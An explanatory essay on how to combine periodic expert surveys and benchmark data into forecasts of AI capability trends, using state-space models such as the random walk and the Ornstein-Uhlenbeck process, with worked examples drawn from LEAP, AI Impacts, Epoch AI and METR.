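# Updating forecasts of AI capability trends from periodic expert judgements

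## What is being forecast, and what the experts are asked

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) progress usually measure how good the best systems are today, estimate how fast they have been improving, and project that rate forward. The capability trend is the rate at which the best systems improve on a stated measure. Its unit depends on the measure, and may be index points per year or doublings of task length per year. Researchers estimate the trend partly from test results and partly by asking people who follow the field. Several organisations now survey experts at intervals, and each round of questions is called a survey wave.

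When a survey is repeated, the trend may have changed since the last wave, so the old answers are partly out of date. They are still useful, though, and a new wave on its own only records what some busy people thought on one occasion. A forecaster therefore needs a rule for how far to move an old estimate when new answers come in. Engineers and economists have long had such rules for changing quantities that nobody can observe directly. The rules apply to AI surveys in principle, though no published work seems to have carried out the whole procedure on AI survey data.

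### Why the trend is hidden

Benchmarks are the usual way to measure AI systems. Each is a fixed set of problems on which a system scores between 0 and 100%. A benchmark can distinguish between systems only within a limited range of ability. Two early language models of very different ability would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and two recent ones would both get nearly full marks on an easy test. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under researchers' direction.

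Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%, and the slope fixes how quickly the score climbs from there. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the data, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through the other models and tests that link them.

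The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The paper anchors the scale to one easy benchmark, and Epoch rescales it for the published index. A one-point difference on the index is therefore meaningful only when compared with a familiar gap between models, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the paper's own scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, scores 2.65.

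METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a plainer unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Ho and colleagues found a strong straight-line relation between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), so steady growth in the score corresponds to repeated doubling of the horizon.

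Both measures contain error. Companies specialise, and some Claude models, for example, do better at coding than their overall capability score predicts and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Many of the scores in the index come from outside testers who run the models in different software set-ups. Both measures also move in jumps, because they depend on when companies release models and when testers get to them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon on METR's benchmark was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The underlying trend is unlikely to have jumped in those eighteen days.

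The trend is harder to estimate than the level because it is a difference between levels and includes the errors of both. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier grows by 0.55 capability units per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Even with several years of data, that interval extends about a fifth either side of the estimate, and it assumes that one straight line describes the whole period. If the slope changed during those years, a long run of data gives a precise average of the old and new slopes, which may differ from today's slope. A short run avoids this problem but includes few models. This difficulty is the main reason to want a second source of information, and expert judgement is the obvious candidate.

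### Who answers, and how often

There are four prominent recurring sources of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have published AI papers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of that survey and compares them with one from 2016. Metaculus is a public forecasting website. The AI Futures Project, the small group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes quarterly updates of its own forecasts.

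| Source | Who answers | How often | Do the same people return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy staff; also proven forecasters and a public sample | Monthly, on changing topics | Yes, with some drop-out |
| AI Impacts | Researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Mostly not |
| Metaculus | Anyone who registers | Continuously | As each person chooses |
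| AI Futures Project | A few of its own forecasters | Quarterly | Yes |

LEAP comes closest to what a tracking procedure needs. In its first three waves, which began in June 2025, 339 experts completed at least one survey, alongside 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and adds prizes for accuracy. The number of experts who finished fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. Among the experts who took part, 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited, and 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the main results barely changed,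 though reweighting can only correct for recorded traits.

The survey is monthly, but its topic changes from month to month, so the interval that matters for tracking one quantity is the time between two askings of the same question. The first question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated, on how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, returned in the eighth wave, about nine months after it was first asked, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The same wave included new questions on METR's time horizon. Other waves bear on the trend only indirectly. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the wave of June and July 2026, in which panelists forecast disease deaths, life expectancy and economic growth under slow or rapid AI progress. These forecasts describe what would follow from a trend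 and give little information about which trend is under way.

AI Impacts surveys more people, but less often. It had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when it widened the pool from two publication venues to six. Researchers have matched some respondents to their own 2016 answers, but each round mostly draws a new sample, so the average can change because different people answered as well as because people changed their minds. Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence interval around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because there were more respondents, not because their views had converged. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what the average researcher thinks, but does not by itself reduce uncertainty about the future of AI.

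The wording of the question also matters. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which an event will have a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the event by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first wording put a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 17 years away. Answers to the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the two surveys. If the mix of wordings stays the same from one round to the next, most of the effect should drop out of the change between rounds, though it will still affect the level of each forecast.

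Metaculus lets people revise a forecast at any time, so it has a figure for every day, though that figure may include forecasts that people have not revisited for months. Some of the forecasters are now AI systems. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the site's seasonal tournament for the first time in September 2026, and two others finished in the top five. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, by contrast, come from a handful of named people who give their reasons. Because these people work together, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

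Almost all of these sources ask for dates, for the level of some measure in a given year, or for the probability of an event, rather than for the trend itself. LEAP often asks for a central estimate and for the values that the respondent thinks the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Some of its questions ask respondents to forecast the panel's future opinions rather than AI progress itself, for example whether in 2030 the average panelist will describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute itself made an error over this kind of wording in its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, and revised the text after readers pointed it out. AI Impacts perhaps comes closest to asking about the trend directly, with a question on whether progress in the respondent's own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% chose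 the second half and 17% the first, which indicates that progress sped up but not by how much.

### Combining two uncertain numbers

A belief about a number has a centre and a spread. The variance measures the spread as the average squared distance from the centre. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the number, so it is easier to picture. If the values follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two.

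Suppose that a traveller weighs a suitcase twice before a flight with a limit of 23 kg. A luggage scale, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, shows 21. An old bathroom scale, with a standard deviation of 2 kg, shows 26. The plain average is 23.5, and the traveller starts unpacking. But the plain average treats the scales as equally good. Give the luggage scale a weight w and the bathroom scale the remainder, 1 − w. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

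w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4.

With equal weights the variance is 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the bathroom scale (variance 1). The variance is smallest at w = 0.8. The estimate is then 22 kg, so the case can fly, and it has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.9 kg.

The best weights are proportional to the precision of each reading, which is 1 divided by its variance. The scales have precisions of 1 and 1/4, so the weights are four to one. The precisions also add up, so the combined estimate has a precision of 5/4, which is a variance of 0.8 again. Even a poor second reading helps a little if it gets little weight. The rule depends on the errors being unrelated. If a heavy coat was lying on the case both times, both scales read high, and no choice of weights will correct for it.

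One of the two numbers can be an expectation instead of a scale reading. A traveller who expected 21 kg, give or take 1, before weighing anything would do the same calculation with the bathroom scale's reading of 26 kg. The belief held before a reading is called the prior, and the belief after it is called the posterior. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next reading.

### When the quantity moves

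A capability trend may change between rounds of expert judgement, so a forecast of it becomes less certain as time passes without new information. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a forecaster is estimating the growth rate of a capability index in points per year, and starts with a best guess of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. This belief is vague, with roughly a two in three chance that the rate is between 2 and 14 and some chance that the index is not growing at all. Suppose also that unpredictable change adds 4 to the variance each year. With no new information, the best guess stays at 8, but the variance rises from 36 to 40 after one year and to 44 after two.

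Then a survey comes in with an error variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points. It is much more precise than the old belief, so the estimate moves most of the way towards it, and the variance of the estimate falls to somewhat below 9. The variance starts to rise again the next day, so a plot of the forecaster's uncertainty would show a slow climb between surveys and a drop at each one.

So far this section has dealt with the current trend, but people who use forecasts more often want to know the level of AI in a future year or the date it will pass some threshold. These are uncertain in a different way. If surveys reduced the standard deviation of the invented growth rate to 3 points per year, the level five years from now would still have a standard deviation of 15 points, even if the rate never changed again. For dates, the effect of an error also depends on its direction. A threshold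 40 points away would take five years to reach at 8 points per year, eight years at 5, and about 3.6 years at 11, so the date moves more when growth is 3 points slower than expected than when it is 3 points faster.

Real forecasts widen similarly with distance. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts of the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, and the standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is more than eleven times the bottom. Their interval for the slope alone, carried forward three years through their formula for the horizon, gives a ratio of about eleven, so the range seems to include almost no allowance for the trend changing during those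 years.

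## A model of a trend that moves

Ho and colleagues carried a single slope forward for three years. A forecaster who thinks that the slope may change on the way has to write down how it may change, because the width of a long-range forecast depends heavily on that assumption. The usual tool is a state-space model, which is a pair of equations. One describes how a hidden quantity, the state, moves over time. The other describes how each observation depends on the state. In the running example the state is the current trend g, in index points per year, and a survey reading y is the trend plus an error:

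y = g + e, where e has mean 0 and variance r.

Describing the trend with a single number assumes that a single number can describe capability, which is a simplification. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that one factor accounts for about three-quarters of the variance that twelve benchmarks share. But with the best-fitting prediction methods, several factors predicted left-out benchmarks slightly better than one did.

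### Three assumptions about change

The simplest state equation is a fixed trend. After any interval of Δ years,

g(t + Δ) = g(t).

The interval adds no variance. The only uncertainty is about one unchanging number, so more data always reduce it. Anyone who draws a straight line through benchmark results is using this model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted such lines to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. They predicted a general capability score from the release date, then results on particular benchmarks from that score. To test the method, they sorted 38 models by date into four groups, fitted the lines to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The best version had a typical error of about 8 percentage points on frontier models, so a fixed trend can do quite well over short periods. But a fixed trend cannot allow for new techniques,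 and they warned that their forecasts took no account of models that spend more computation while answering, which was new at the time.

A random walk does leave room. The trend starts each interval where it ended the last one and then shifts by an unpredictable amount:

g(t + Δ) = g(t) + w, where w has mean 0 and variance qΔ.

If today's trend has variance P, the trend Δ years from now has variance P + qΔ, where q is the process noise. With the invented value q = 4, the trend, measured in points per year, typically shifts by 1 over three months, 2 over one year and 4 over four years. Upward and downward shifts are equally likely, so the best guess does not change.

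Under the third model the trend also wanders, but something pulls it back towards a long-run value. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. Gabih, Kondakji and colleagues (2014), in *Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization in a Market with Gaussian Drift*, applied it to an investor who wants to know the average rate of return on a stock. The investor cannot see that rate, but sees the stock's returns and receives expert opinions on set dates. The situation is close to that of an AI forecaster, with the capability index in place of the stock price. In the notation used here, their equation is

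dg = α(δ − g)dt + β dB.

The left side is the change in the trend over a very short time dt. The long-run value is δ, and α is the speed of the pull towards it. B is a random walk in continuous time, and β sets the size of the random shifts, so β² does the work of q. Over an interval of Δ years, the gap between the trend and δ shrinks on average by the factor e^(−αΔ), and the variance of the trend becomes

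e^(−2αΔ)P + (β²/2α)(1 − e^(−2αΔ)).

(The lemma in which Gabih and colleagues state this formula omits the 2 in the second exponent, but their proof includes it.) As Δ grows, both exponentials vanish and the variance approaches β²/(2α), whatever P was, because the pull eventually cancels old shifts as fast as new ones arrive.

The table shows how much variance each model accumulates from a moment when the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The parameters, again invented, are q = β² = 4 and α = 0.2, which give a ceiling of 10.

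| Time since the trend was known | Fixed trend | Random walk | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 1 year | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 0 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 10 years | 0 | 40 | 9.8 |
| 20 years | 0 | 80 | 10.0 |

The random walk and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process are almost the same over the few months between surveys, but they differ greatly over a decade or more. A forecaster could not distinguish them using only a handful of surveys, and would not need to for short-term tracking.

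The starting belief in the running example has a variance of 36, well above the ceiling of 10. Even with no survey, the variance falls to 27 after one year and to 13.5 after five. The forecaster has learned nothing in that time, and the reduction comes entirely from the assumption that the trend will return to a known value. Gabih and colleagues assume that their investor knows all the parameters, but the long-run value for AI is hard to determine. Epoch AI fits a slope of 14 points per year to record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 to the record-setters among earlier kinds of model. Neither is obviously the rate that progress will return to.

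The random walk needs no such number, which makes it the safer default. But over long periods it gives too much probability to a negative trend, which is impossible because a record score cannot fall. If the trend is 8 today and q is 4, the model gives almost a one in five chance that the trend will be negative in twenty years. This matters less over the next five or ten years.

### From the trend to the level

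Suppose the trend follows a random walk and the forecaster knows today's level of the index. The level h years from now is today's level plus the growth over those h years. If today's trend continued unchanged, that growth would be h times g, with variance h²P.

The trend also shifts on the way, and an early shift matters more than a late one. A shift that arrives u years from now changes the growth rate for the remaining h − u years, so it moves the final level by h − u times its own size. The shifts during a short time du have variance q du and therefore add (h − u)²q du to the variance of the final level. Because the shifts are independent, their variances add up:

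q ∫₀ʰ (h − u)² du = qh³/3.

The forecast variance of the level is then

h²P + qh³/3.

The next table gives its square root for the invented q = 4, with different degrees of knowledge about today's trend.

| Years ahead | Trend known to ±6 | Trend known to ±3 | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 70.2 | 47.3 | 36.5 |

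With the starting belief of 8 ± 6, the best guess is that the index will rise by 40 points in five years. The standard deviation is 32.7, so a 95% range runs from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 105, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. Knowing today's trend exactly would narrow the range to a rise of between about 14 and 66 points. The remaining spread comes from shifts in the trend that have not yet happened, so no survey of the present trend can remove it.

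The two parts of the variance are equal when h = 3P/q. If the trend is known to ±6, this happens at a horizon of 27 years, so uncertainty about today's trend is the larger part for most practical forecasts. If the trend is known to ±3, it happens at less than seven years. Better knowledge of today's trend therefore improves near forecasts more than distant ones.

Under the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the trend's variance is bounded, and the level's variance eventually grows in proportion to h instead of h³. With the parameters above and today's trend known exactly, the level's standard deviation twenty years ahead is about 36 points, compared with 103 under the random walk.

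The formula leaves out error in today's level. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, holds the record in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the model runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Including an error of that size would nearly double the smallest figure in the table, from 1.2 to 2.3, but would hardly change the five-year figures.

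The same source publishes a forecast based on a fixed trend. Its 90% prediction interval is 8.0 points wide on 9 June 2026, the date of the last record, and 10.1 points wide on 1 January 2027. The interval allows for error in the fitted line and for the scatter of individual models around it, but not for a change in the slope. This omission is harmless over less than seven months, since a process noise of 4 would add a standard deviation of only about half a point, but it would be serious in a forecast for 2031.

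### How much the real slope has varied

So far q has been an invented number. The scores on the real index give some idea of how much its growth rate changes, and these are the slopes between four record-setting models in Epoch AI's table:

| From | To | Rise in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 16.2 | 20.2 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
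| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 7.4 | 15.0 |

These slopes suggest that the trend slowed by almost 8 points per year and then sped up by 2 or 3, but they depend a good deal on where each stretch begins and ends. If the first stretch starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 instead of Claude 3 Opus, its slope is 9.3 points per year instead of 20.2, because the two models' scores differ by only 0.3 points but their releases were almost a year apart.

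This happens because a record stays flat until someone releases a better model, then jumps. A stretch that starts at the end of a long plateau and ends with a large jump will look steep. The plateaus have been shorter since GPT-4's year at the top. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

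More frequent records are of limited help because errors in the scores affect the slope more over short intervals. If two records are seven weeks apart and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the slope between them has a standard deviation of about 16 points per year, which is larger than the trend.

The scores also change after publication. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and refits everything else as models and benchmarks are added, so old scores can move by a few points. In an earlier edition of the table, Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 was 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro and therefore not a record. By September the score had risen to 162.5, which made it a record. This revision and a small one to GPT-5.2 Pro were enough to raise the last slope in the table from 12.7 to 15.0.

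Calculations that look for a bend in the trend are even more sensitive. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index for its own models, gives a recent slope of 67.4 points per year if the bend is at Claude Opus 4.6, but 28.8 if it is at Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in that line. Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2024 using a much longer run of models, so the slope of the trend has probably changed over time. It is harder to establish how often it changes and by how much.

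### Choosing the process noise

The standard way to estimate q from data is maximum likelihood: try many values and keep the one under which the actual observations were most probable. For each candidate value, the model gives a prediction for the next survey and a variance for that prediction. Call the gap between the reading and the prediction v, and its predicted variance S. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is

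−½ Σ (ln S + v²/S),

with one term for each survey. If q is too small, S is small, the actual gaps are large in comparison, and v²/S becomes large. If q is too large, the predictions are so vague that almost any reading would have been compatible with them, and the ln S term lowers the score. The best value lies between these extremes.

Survey error also makes results differ from one survey to the next, which makes q hard to estimate. If the errors are independent, the difference between two surveys Δ years apart has variance qΔ + 2r. With the invented values q = 4 and r = 9, the variance is 22 for surveys one year apart, and only 4 of that comes from movement in the trend. For surveys ten years apart, the variance is 58, and movement contributes 40. Estimating q therefore requires a long record as well as a large panel. AI Impacts has been repeating its survey for longer than any other source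 described earlier, and it has only three rounds.

The alternative is to estimate q from benchmark scores, but the three slopes above barely constrain it. Errors in the scores alone would give the first change in slope, from 20.2 to 12.6, a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the second, from 12.6 to 15.0, one of about 5.6. Under the random-walk model, a q of about 36 fits the slopes best, but they are still nearly half as probable if q is 0, meaning that the trend never moved, or if q is 300. This rough calculation treats the errors in the four scores as independent and normally distributed. A forecaster could use these data to defend a wide range of values for q, including the 4 in the running example.

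A full analysis using every model in the index would do better than this, but probably not by enough to remove the problem. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with no acceleration. It gave false positives in 38% of cases on average, and in as many as 54% in the noisier or shorter simulations.

So the choice of q has to rest partly on judgement, which is better made openly. The square root of q is easier to think about, because it is the typical change in the growth rate over a year. A forecaster can ask how surprising it would be if next year's rate differed from this year's by 2 points, or by 6. The answers give a prior distribution for q, which the likelihood then reweights. With so little data available now, the posterior will stay close to the prior.

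The choice of q matters more as surveys improve the forecaster's knowledge of the current trend. If the trend is known only to ±6, raising q from 1 to 16 increases the standard deviation of a five-year forecast from 30.7 to 39.6 points. If the trend is known exactly, the same change increases it from 6.5 to 25.8 points. A forecaster who cannot decide between the two values can combine their forecasts with equal weight. With the trend known exactly, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 19 points and puts more probability on extreme outcomes than a normal distribution with the same spread.

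## Turning survey answers into a measurement of the trend

The equation y = g + e assumes that experts report the current trend, but most survey questions are about a level, a date or a probability. The forecaster has to work out which trend each answer implies and how uncertain that estimate is.

### Scores, dates and probabilities

A forecast of a level is the easiest to convert. If an index stands at L today and an expert forecasts its value h years ahead, the measurement equation is

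y = L + hg + e,

where e is the expert's error. Subtracting L and dividing by h gives a reading of the trend, with an error of e/h. An expert who puts the index 40 points higher in five years implies a trend of 8 points per year.

Any error in L carries over into the trend. A standard deviation of 2 points in today's level, which is about right for the record holder in Epoch AI's data, adds 4 to the variance of the implied trend if the question looks one year ahead, but only 0.16 if it looks five years ahead. Longer questions are better in this respect, but they have a drawback of their own. A five-year forecast describes average growth over five years, and the expert may expect growth to change. Under the random walk this makes no difference, because the best guess for future growth is today's trend. Under the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process the equation becomes

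y = L + h[δ + k(g − δ)] + e, where k = (1 − e^(−αh))/(αh).

With the invented value α = 0.2, k is 0.91 for a one-year question and 0.63 for a five-year one. The five-year answer therefore contains less information about the current trend and more about where the expert thinks the trend will settle.

Benchmark scores need another step because they cannot rise above 100%. Ho and colleagues use a formula in which a score p implies a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty plus ln(p/(1 − p)) divided by the benchmark's slope. In the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues told panelists that the best score on FrontierMath was 19%, and the median expert forecast 75% by the end of 2030. That forecast implies a rise of 2.55 in ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 0.45 per year. A forecast of 60% would imply 0.32 per year and a forecast of 90% would imply 0.64, so a difference of 15 percentage points changes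 the implied trend more near the top of the scale. A forecast of 100% has no finite equivalent, so it shows only that the expert expects a trend fast enough to reach the top of the scale by that date.

If an expert instead says that the index will reach a threshold c in T years, the implied trend is

g = (c − L)/T.

The result depends on whether the answers are averaged before or after they are converted to trends. Suppose the threshold is 40 points away and two experts answer 4 years and 10 years. Their implied trends are 10 and 4 points per year, which average 7. Averaging the times first gives 7 years, which implies a trend of 5.7 points per year. Medians avoid this problem because the conversion only reverses the order of the answers, so the middle one stays in the middle. They are also less affected by extreme answers. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the number of years until a 50%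 chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310 (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

A probability is harder to use. Suppose that an expert's belief about the level h years from now follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the expert gives a probability p that the index will be above c by then. The measurement equation is

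c + s Φ⁻¹(p) = L + hg + e,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to p. It is zero when p is 50%, so s drops out and the answer works like a forecast of the level. Away from 50% the forecaster has to know s. With a threshold 40 points away and five years to reach it, a probability of 30% implies a trend of 7.0 points per year if s is 10 and 5.9 if s is 20. A probability of 5% implies 4.7 or 1.4. On its own, then, a small probability is nearly useless as a measurement of the trend.

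Asking for more than one point on the same distribution solves this. LEAP's 25% and 75% values are about 1.35 standard deviations apart if the belief is normal, so they give s directly. AI Impacts asks for three years or three probabilities. Earlier analyses fitted a two-parameter curve to those three answers, but such a curve cannot always pass through all of them. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, using more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast.

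The definition of the event had a much larger effect. Under the earlier method, the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and even odds by 2110 that they could do every occupation. A forecaster who treated these as the same threshold would get two trends that differ by a factor of about 3.6. Few people would expect a 63-year gap between the two, even though tasks and occupations may not be quite the same thing.

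### Two answers about the time horizon

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included two questions that measure nearly the same trend. Both were about the time horizon at 80% success on METR's software tasks, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. If the level L is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, the trend is in doublings per year and the equations above apply.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days. The Institute also asked when a model would achieve 80% success on tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more, and the median answer was 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.41 doublings between April 2026 and some date in 2030. The table gives the doubling time implied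 by each answer, with a range for the second because 2030 could mean any date in that year.

| Group | Horizon by end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year for tasks of 8 hours or more | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | 2030 | 560 to 710 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | 2028 | 260 to 410 days |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days | 2037 | 1,620 to 1,770 days |

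The experts may expect a slowdown, but it would have to be severe. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means one doubling every 890 to 1,180 days, so progress would have to drop to about a fifth of its 2026 pace in January 2027 and stay there. An expert could believe this, for instance because they expect a shortage of money or chips, but it is a strong view for a typical panel member to hold. The public's answers are even stranger, because they imply a doubling in the first eight months and then less than one and a half doublings in the next ten years.

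The wording explains part of the gap. A model with an 80% horizon of exactly 8 hours would succeed on less than 80% of tasks that take 8 hours "or more", because some of them are longer. Suppose respondents had 16-hour tasks in mind. At one doubling every 216 days, the horizon would reach 16 hours in April 2028, still well before 2030. For the two answers to agree at that pace, respondents would have to have pictured tasks of 115 to 370 hours, or roughly three to nine working weeks. Some may have confused the horizon with how long an AI system can run by itself, a misreading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects, but it is hard to say which way this would have moved their answers.

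The answers may also be inconsistent with each other. A respondent can answer a question about December by extending the baseline on the screen, and a question about a distant milestone by picking a year that feels right. In LEAP's first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. In the eighth wave, the gap between the two implied doubling times is smallest for superforecasters and largest for the public. If the gap reflected a reasoned forecast of a slowdown, it would not obviously follow that order. This evidence is only suggestive because the groups differ in many other ways. The written reasons that LEAP collects with its forecasts would be a better test.

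Taking medians probably didn't cause the discrepancy. If every respondent expected steady growth, each at a different rate, the same person would give the median answer to both questions and the two medians would be consistent.

In doublings per year, the experts' answers are about 1.7 and 0.6. Averaging them would give a trend that matches neither. It seems better to use the short question to measure the current trend and the long one as weak evidence about later growth, and so about δ and α in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model.

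The short question is sensitive to the starting level. The Mythos preview's horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes appeared three days before the survey closed. If the forecaster pairs the same median of 3.4 hours with that new level, the implied doubling time becomes almost five years. Most of the panel had presumably answered before that result appeared, so the right starting level is the one respondents saw, even if it was out of date when the survey results came out.

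METR also revises its measurements after publication. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes how correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. An error of that size in the starting level would move the implied trend by 0.46 doublings per year on a question 255 days ahead, more than a quarter of the estimate, but by less than 0.1 on a question about 2030.

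### Forecasts of what a panel will say

Some LEAP questions measure the trend less directly. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of that year, that each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first release of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that this was an error, because a predicted share of votes is not the probability of the outcome.

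The difference is easy to see in a small model. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects a share a of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not happen, a share b will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

ap + b(1 − p).

If the panel is always right, a is 100%, b is 0%, and the expected share equals p. If a is 90% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% implies a p of about 16%. If the panel is less reliable, with a at 70% and b at 20%, the same answer implies a p of 6%.

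Even this assumes that respondents worked out an average. The expert whose p is 16% thinks the most likely outcome is that progress will not be rapid and 10% of the panel will say it was. An expert with this belief who tries to name the most likely result will answer 10%. One who reads the question quickly and gives a personal probability will answer 16%, and one who calculates the expected share will answer 23%. The same belief can produce any of these three answers, and the survey data do not show which method each respondent used.

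The institute's researchers asked in this way because they can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Stubborn panelists also have to consider what their peers will think. This format suits the study of forecasting skill, but for measuring a trend, too many steps separate the quantity from the answer, and the scenarios are broad categories with no scale. The 28% of panelists whom the average expert expected to choose slow progress could have in mind anything from a complete halt to the considerable advances in that scenario's description. I would leave the question out of the filter, because the variance needed to make it harmless would be so large that the question would have almost no weight.

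The eighth wave's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) suits the equations better because it asked for a probability and a date. It asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does, though that year includes the time it takes to persuade a majority. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050.

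The second figure is conditional on the first. If one person held both beliefs, their overall chance by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 based on the panel's other answers. A forecaster who converted 2050 into a trend without this adjustment would get too high a value.

### What a large panel is worth

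Once the forecaster has a reading of the trend from each expert, the next step is to combine them. *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (Nash, 2019) treats people's estimates like sensor readings and weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. Nash tested this method on sixty rounds of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers economic variables. It beat a rival weighting rule at all five forecast horizons, although he first used the rival rule to select the better forecasters. The method assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is hard to defend for a panel on AI.

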